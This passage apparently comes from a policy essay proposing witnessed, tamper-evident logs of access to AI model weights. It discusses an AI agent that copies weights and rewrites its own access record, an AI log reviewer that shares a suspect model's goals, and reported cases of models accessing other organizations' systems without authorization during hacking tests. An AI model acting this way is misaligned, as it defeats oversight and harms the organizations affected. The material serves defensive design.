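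An agent that had copied weights would have the same reason as a human administrator to delete or relabel the entry, and could do it faster. Rebuilding the tree takes little computing power, so an agent in control of the log server could finish before anyone read an alert. Witnesses would refuse the altered tree automatically. They also run outside the developer's network, but an agent skilled at finding software flaws might attack several that use the same program.

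If a developer uses AI to read its logs, internal review may be less likely to catch misconduct by an AI agent than by a person. A reviewer built on the same model as the suspect might share its goals or blind spots. Witnesses would preserve the evidence for a person or a different model to examine later, though they would not correct a bad review.

### Managers with an incident to hide

Internal controls offer little protection against managers, who can order an administrator to edit the log and tell the security team to drop the matter. Suppose an on-call engineer receives an alert on 3 March about an unexplained copy of a model and closes it as a false alarm. In June the company confirms a theft and tells its insurer that it had no earlier warning. Managers may then want to change the record of the closed alert more than the entry for the copy, because the alert is evidence that the company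 did have a warning.

A developer should therefore record alerts, and who closed them, in the same log as the accesses. Nobody could then remove the March alert in June without the witnesses noticing. Managers could still order a copy that bypassed the key service, or give a false explanation for an accurate entry. The main check on such orders is an employee who refuses or reports them.

Honest managers could benefit from the same evidence. After the FBI searched his home, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and fed reporters false stories about the breach and his employer's response. The company's share price fell by about 20%, losing it more than $4 billion in market value. A company facing such stories could use a witnessed log to show that it had not altered its records since the incident, though it would still have to persuade people that the records were complete.

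### Is the developer the adversary?

People who design security for model weights worry mainly about outsiders and disloyal staff. For the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues imagine a state operation equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending up to $1 billion. This view of the threat supports the objection that outside witnesses would not help, because a state with those resources would avoid making a log entry. It could read the weights from a server's memory or recruit someone who already loads the model every day. The log would pass every test without revealing the theft, and the developer would have done better to spend the money on limiting how much data can leave the building.

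The documented cases can't refute this. DigiNotar's intruder and Sharp each exposed an internet address through a momentary lapse, but a thief who made no such mistake would be less likely to appear in a court file.

The opposing view starts with the period after an incident, when outsiders ask for records and the developer decides what to give them. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about security incidents and safeguards. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents. The demands show that regulators ask for such records, but they are not evidence that either company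 altered any.

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told OpenAI to preserve its records, including those showing when it became aware of the July incident, and warned that courts could impose sanctions for losing them. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) required OpenAI to identify anyone who had destroyed a relevant document and explain when, how and why. Whoever compiled the response also had to supply an affidavit of compliance. These instructions rely heavily on truthful answers. An official who receives an ordinary access log can't tell from the file whether someone edited it beforehand.

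The threat of punishment deters a developer from doctoring its access records only if managers expect to be caught. Mozilla's warning to WoSign about further backdating had the same weakness. Defenders of the developers could argue that the law is already a deterrent, because destroying evidence can cost a company more than the original incident and usually requires several people to keep quiet. No AI developer is publicly known to have doctored its access records, and OpenAI published its own technical report on the July incident, which admitted that staff had missed earlier warnings.

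In Certificate Transparency, the CA was always the suspect. An intruder made DigiNotar's false certificates, testers made some of Symantec's, and WoSign's chief executive authorized the backdating of certificates. In every case the CA's signature was on the certificate, and browser makers held the CA responsible without having to decide who inside it was to blame. A developer is usually the victim of a weight theft, so treating it as a suspect seems less natural. The developer and its regulator want the same thing from the log until the theft comes to light, but afterwards the developer may want the theft to look smaller, more recent or harder to foresee.

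Theft by a state can therefore lead to the problem that witnesses address. Suppose an intelligence agency finds a developer's model running abroad a year after the theft. Witnesses would not have stopped the thief, but the regulator would now want to know what the developer's staff had seen and when, and the developer would have to give evidence about its own negligence. Even a thief who avoided the key service might have triggered an alert that somebody closed.

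The comparison below assumes that the developer has the key service, approvals, network counts and outside readers described earlier, and that enough witnesses are honest.

| Actor | Act | Detection without witnesses | Detection with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Deletes the entries for a theft | Likely if a copy of the log is out of reach | At the next checkpoint |
| State-backed thief | Takes weights without creating an entry | Perhaps, from network counts | No better |
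| Employee | Gives a false reason for an approved access | Perhaps, from network counts or routine checks | No better |
| Log administrator | Edits or deletes an old entry | Only if someone else holds a copy and compares it | At the next checkpoint |
| Cloud provider | Copies weights from a running server | Perhaps, from counts the provider does not control | No better |
| Cloud provider | Revises its own records during a dispute | Unlikely | At the next checkpoint, if the provider's log also has witnesses |
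| AI agent | Rewrites the record of its own access | Only if it cannot reach every copy | At the next checkpoint, unless it also controls enough witnesses |
| Managers | Order staff to remove an old alert | Only if an employee reports it or a reader kept a copy | At the next checkpoint, if the log includes alerts |
| Managers | Order a copy that bypasses the log | Perhaps, from network counts or an employee's report | No better |

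## Choosing the witnesses and the readers

That comparison assumes that enough witnesses are honest and that outside readers read the log. A developer has to recruit both witnesses and readers, and the two jobs suit different organizations. Witnesses need a reliable server but no access to the developer's secrets, and the same witness can serve almost any log, as transparency.dev explains. Readers have to see confidential material and learn what normal work looks like at each company whose log they read.

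A developer could appoint seven respected witnesses but no readers. If an engineer then stole a model, the witnesses would co-sign the log entry for that access and it would stay in the log, but nobody would ask about it. Similarly, Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 appeared in public logs but went unnoticed.

### What could make witnesses fail together

A quorum of 5 out of 7 tolerates two dishonest witnesses, but a single event can affect more than two at once.

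| What witnesses share | How they could fail together |
|---|---|
| Owner | A parent company orders its subsidiaries to sign a second history |
| Funding | A developer that pays several witnesses threatens to stop |
| Legal jurisdiction | One court order makes them stop signing or hand over their keys |
| Software | One flaw lets an attacker get a false history signed by all of them |
| Hosting | One cloud provider has an outage or a dishonest administrator |
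| Staff | One contractor looks after several witnesses' servers |

In Sigsum's first production policy, subsidiaries of one company run all three witnesses and both logs, so no quorum among the witnesses protects users against that company. Rudberg expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

The ArmoredWitness devices have many custodians, which makes it harder to pressure all of them, but the devices all depend on Google's TrustFabric team.

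Witnesses with separate owners can still share software or services. IPng runs its witnesses with TrustFabric's OmniWitness program. Google's server witnesses store their data and keys in Google's cloud, according to transparency.dev. IPng's testing witness and the one run by Geomys both use the log lists from witness-network.org and pick up changes within minutes, so a mistake in those lists could stop several witnesses at once from signing the same log.

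For a quorum of 5 out of 7, a reasonable rule is that no more than two witnesses should share an owner, funder, country, program, host or employee. The panel would then need at least four owners, four countries and four separately written programs, and the programs may be the hardest to find.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower test for the outside organizations that assess its models. They shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that one of these organizations, the nonprofit METR, is not independent enough. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would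 probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Such ties matter more for readers than for witnesses, because a witness's software accepts or rejects a proof automatically. A witness who helped a friend by signing two conflicting histories of the log would also leave signed evidence, while a reader who accepts a friend's weak explanation for a copied model leaves much less evidence.

### A panel of seven with three members under one owner

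Suppose a developer appoints seven witnesses, five of whom must sign: a cloud provider, an insurer, a rival developer, a university, a civil-society group, its own country's AI institute and a foreign one. A holding company then gains control of the cloud provider, the insurer and the rival, and agrees to help the developer hide a copied model.

The developer prepares two histories, a true one that includes the copy and a false one that omits it, and sends each honest witness only one.

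| Witnesses | Signatures on the true history | Signatures on the false history |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, insurer, rival developer | 3 | 3 |
| University, civil-society group | 2 | 0 |
| Domestic institute, foreign institute | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The key service accepts the true history and releases the key, while a regulator receives the false history with five valid co-signatures. The holding company can also stop the log at any time by having its three witnesses refuse to sign, because the other four are one short of the five needed.

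Raising the quorum to six would prevent the split, since five witnesses would have to sign both histories. But the log would then stop if two witnesses were offline, and the holding company could still block it. It works better to count the company's three witnesses as a single vote, which leaves five votes. If the quorum is four, an attacker would then need three dishonest votes to split the log. Replacing two of the company's three witnesses would restore the original panel.

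The developer should require witnesses to announce a change of owner before it takes effect, because owners don't always disclose one. WoSign, for example, concealed its purchase of StartCom for months. Readers should also compare all seven witnesses' checkpoints, as Benjamin and colleagues recommend for monitors of web certificates. In this case, the checkpoints from the university and the domestic institute would reveal the split.

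### Witnesses that also keep a copy

A witness that only checks consistency takes few resources to run, but it can't make an operator show anyone the entries. Benjamin and colleagues describe a CA that builds its log correctly and then withholds one entry, perhaps by pretending to have an outage, while every consistency proof still passes. Monitors know the missing entry's number, so browser makers can block the certificate with that number, but neither group can see the entry's contents.

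A mirror must obtain the entries before it signs, so it never signs for a withheld entry. Mirrors cost more and may take longer to sign, but browser makers that require them can demand little or no availability from the CA, because monitors can read the mirrors instead. The risk is then an outage at a mirror, which is a reason to have several.

The case for mirrors is stronger for model weights than for certificates because a developer can't take back weights that a thief has already copied. A browser maker can still block a certificate after discovering that its entry is missing.

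A mirror could hold a developer's records without being able to read them. The key service would encrypt each record and its salt for the readers, then sign the commitment together with a hash of the encrypted file. The mirror would check the signature and the file's hash, recompute the log's top hash from the commitments, and store everything before co-signing. If an administrator later deleted the developer's own copy, the mirror would still have the encrypted records. The mirror couldn't tell whether an encrypted file held the right record, but a reader would find out on decrypting it.

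If the key service also required signatures from two of three mirrors, at least one mirror would have each record even if another signed without storing it. At one kilobyte per record and 10,000 accesses a day, each mirror would receive about 3.7 gigabytes a year.

Encrypted records weaken an air gap, because they look random and a machine at the boundary can't screen their contents. Someone who replaced all of them with stolen data would need about 270 years to send out a one-terabyte model, or 27 years for a tenth of it. Someone could also break the encryption later and read a mirror's copy, so the developer should use a post-quantum method and agree on a date for deleting the copy.

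### Candidates for each job

| Candidate | As a witness | As a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Skilled and keen to expose cheating, but could halt a competitor's work by refusing to sign | Unsuitable, because entries reveal release plans and security arrangements |
| Cloud providers | Reliable, but may host the developer or own part of it | Unsuitable if their own staff could be suspects |
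| Government AI institutes | Stable, but subject to political direction | Strong, because they can handle secrets and have links to regulators |
| Evaluators | Suitable, though often small | Strong on expertise, but dependent on the developer for access |
| Insurers | Suitable if they don't share an owner with other witnesses | Motivated to find faults, but may lack expertise |
| Universities | Inexpensive and long-lived | Often too open for such sensitive records |
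| Civil-society groups | Likely to publicize a refusal | Hard to reconcile with their public role |
| Foreign bodies | Beyond the reach of a domestic court order | Difficult where national security rules apply |

Rival developers could sign each other's logs, much as CAs and log operators mirror each other in Chrome's tests. A rival that refused to sign without good reason would risk having others refuse to sign its own log. Cloud providers are harder to include because several have financial interests in the developers they serve. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

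Government institutes already have some experience of confidential work with developers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British think tank RUSI. Its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers, but the US government refocused that body's mandate on national security in 2025. A reader's priorities can therefore change after it is appointed, which is a good reason to have more than one reader.

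Evaluators know the companies well, partly because they work for several at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such evaluators could inadvertently carry knowledge from one company to another. It also found that evaluators often get too little time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

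Reading a log would be continuous work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to an eleven-week study at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a log gained 10,000 entries a day and software matched 99% of them to approvals, reviewing the other 100 at ten minutes each would take a team of that size almost seven hours a day. If the software matched 99.9%, the review would take 40 minutes a day.

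METR took no payment for the study, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. A developer that relies on unpaid readers may get too few of them, but one that pays readers directly can threaten to stop paying. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns readers. Paying readers doesn't guarantee that they'll be diligent, as WoSign's auditor showed.

### What readers learn from withheld material

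A review by METR gives some idea of what confidential readers can add. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and kept a fuller version private. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the private version. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

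The two versions also differed in how certain Anthropic was about AI's effect on research. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The small gap between the estimates mattered because they were so close to two.

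Preparing records for an outsider can reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests. Through this search, Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

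Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they depended on what the company had put in it. A reader of a witnessed log could check whether the developer had left out any entries. If the witnesses had signed a checkpoint for 40,000 entries and the developer handed over 39,999, the reader would know which one was missing.

### Who may see the entries

The checkpoints, the list of witnesses and the names of the readers should be public. Two or three permanent readers should have all the records. An insurer, a court or an employee could receive individual records when needed.

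The records need protection because they would show a thief which servers hold each model and which accounts can reach it. Hurel and colleagues list stolen login details and access that outlasts an evaluation among the risks of letting outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role needs, reading rooms on the company's premises, and a record of every file an evaluator opens. The developer could add that last record to the same log to make readers accountable too.

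A reading room keeps the records inside the building, but a developer that owns the room's computer could filter what it displays. In a similar arrangement today, METR's six embedded staff use equipment and workspace that Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers of a log should install their own machine, keep it in the room, and get the latest checkpoint from the witnesses. The machine could then recompute the top hash from the full set of entries.

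Readers also need freedom to report what they find. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the terms for the embedded staff don't let Anthropic veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions.

In November, Anthropic used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

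Similar terms would suit a weight-access log. The developer could remove the names of employees, servers and unreleased models from a reader's report, but not the fact that someone had copied a model without explanation or that the developer had refused to open certain records.

### When a witness refuses to sign

Some refusals are routine, so witnesses need to know which ones to report and to whom. For a panel of seven with a quorum of five, the rules could be:

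| What happens | Likely cause | Whom the witness tells |
|---|---|---|
| One witness has a different last size on record | A lost reply | The log operator, who tries again |
| One witness gets an invalid proof and the others sign | A fault at that witness, or an attempt to show it a different history | All readers, the same day |
| Three or more witnesses get invalid proofs | A damaged or rewritten log | All readers and witnesses, at once |
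| A witness has two conflicting checkpoints for the same log size | The operator's key has signed two histories | All readers and witnesses at once, then the public |

Before reporting an invalid proof, the witness should ask the operator for another, because someone else could have sent a genuine checkpoint with a useless proof to cause a false alarm. To report the problem, the witness should contact the readers directly, through addresses they exchanged in advance.

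Three refusals stop the key service, so the developer will want to start a new log quickly. Benjamin and colleagues allow a CA to do this after a failure so that websites can still get certificates, but they want browser makers to treat it as an incident. They also recommend limiting which log numbers browsers accept, because a CA could otherwise hide an entry in a log that monitors don't know about. Similarly, a developer's key service could require two readers to sign a replacement log's name and key before accepting it.

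Witnesses can penalize a developer only by stopping the key service, and this has limited effect. Models already in memory keep running, and a determined developer could replace the key service with one that ignores witnesses. Readers who work for an evaluator can publish their findings, but SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it chooses. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but a pledge to cooperate gives those evaluators no power over the company.

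Regulators, insurers and large customers have more leverage. A regulator could open an investigation, an insurer could suspend cover for theft, and a government department could stop buying the developer's services. Their rules should treat a refusal to co-sign as sufficient grounds for these penalties. For example, an insurance policy might suspend cover after 72 hours without a properly co-signed checkpoint, so the insurer would not first have to prove who had altered the log.
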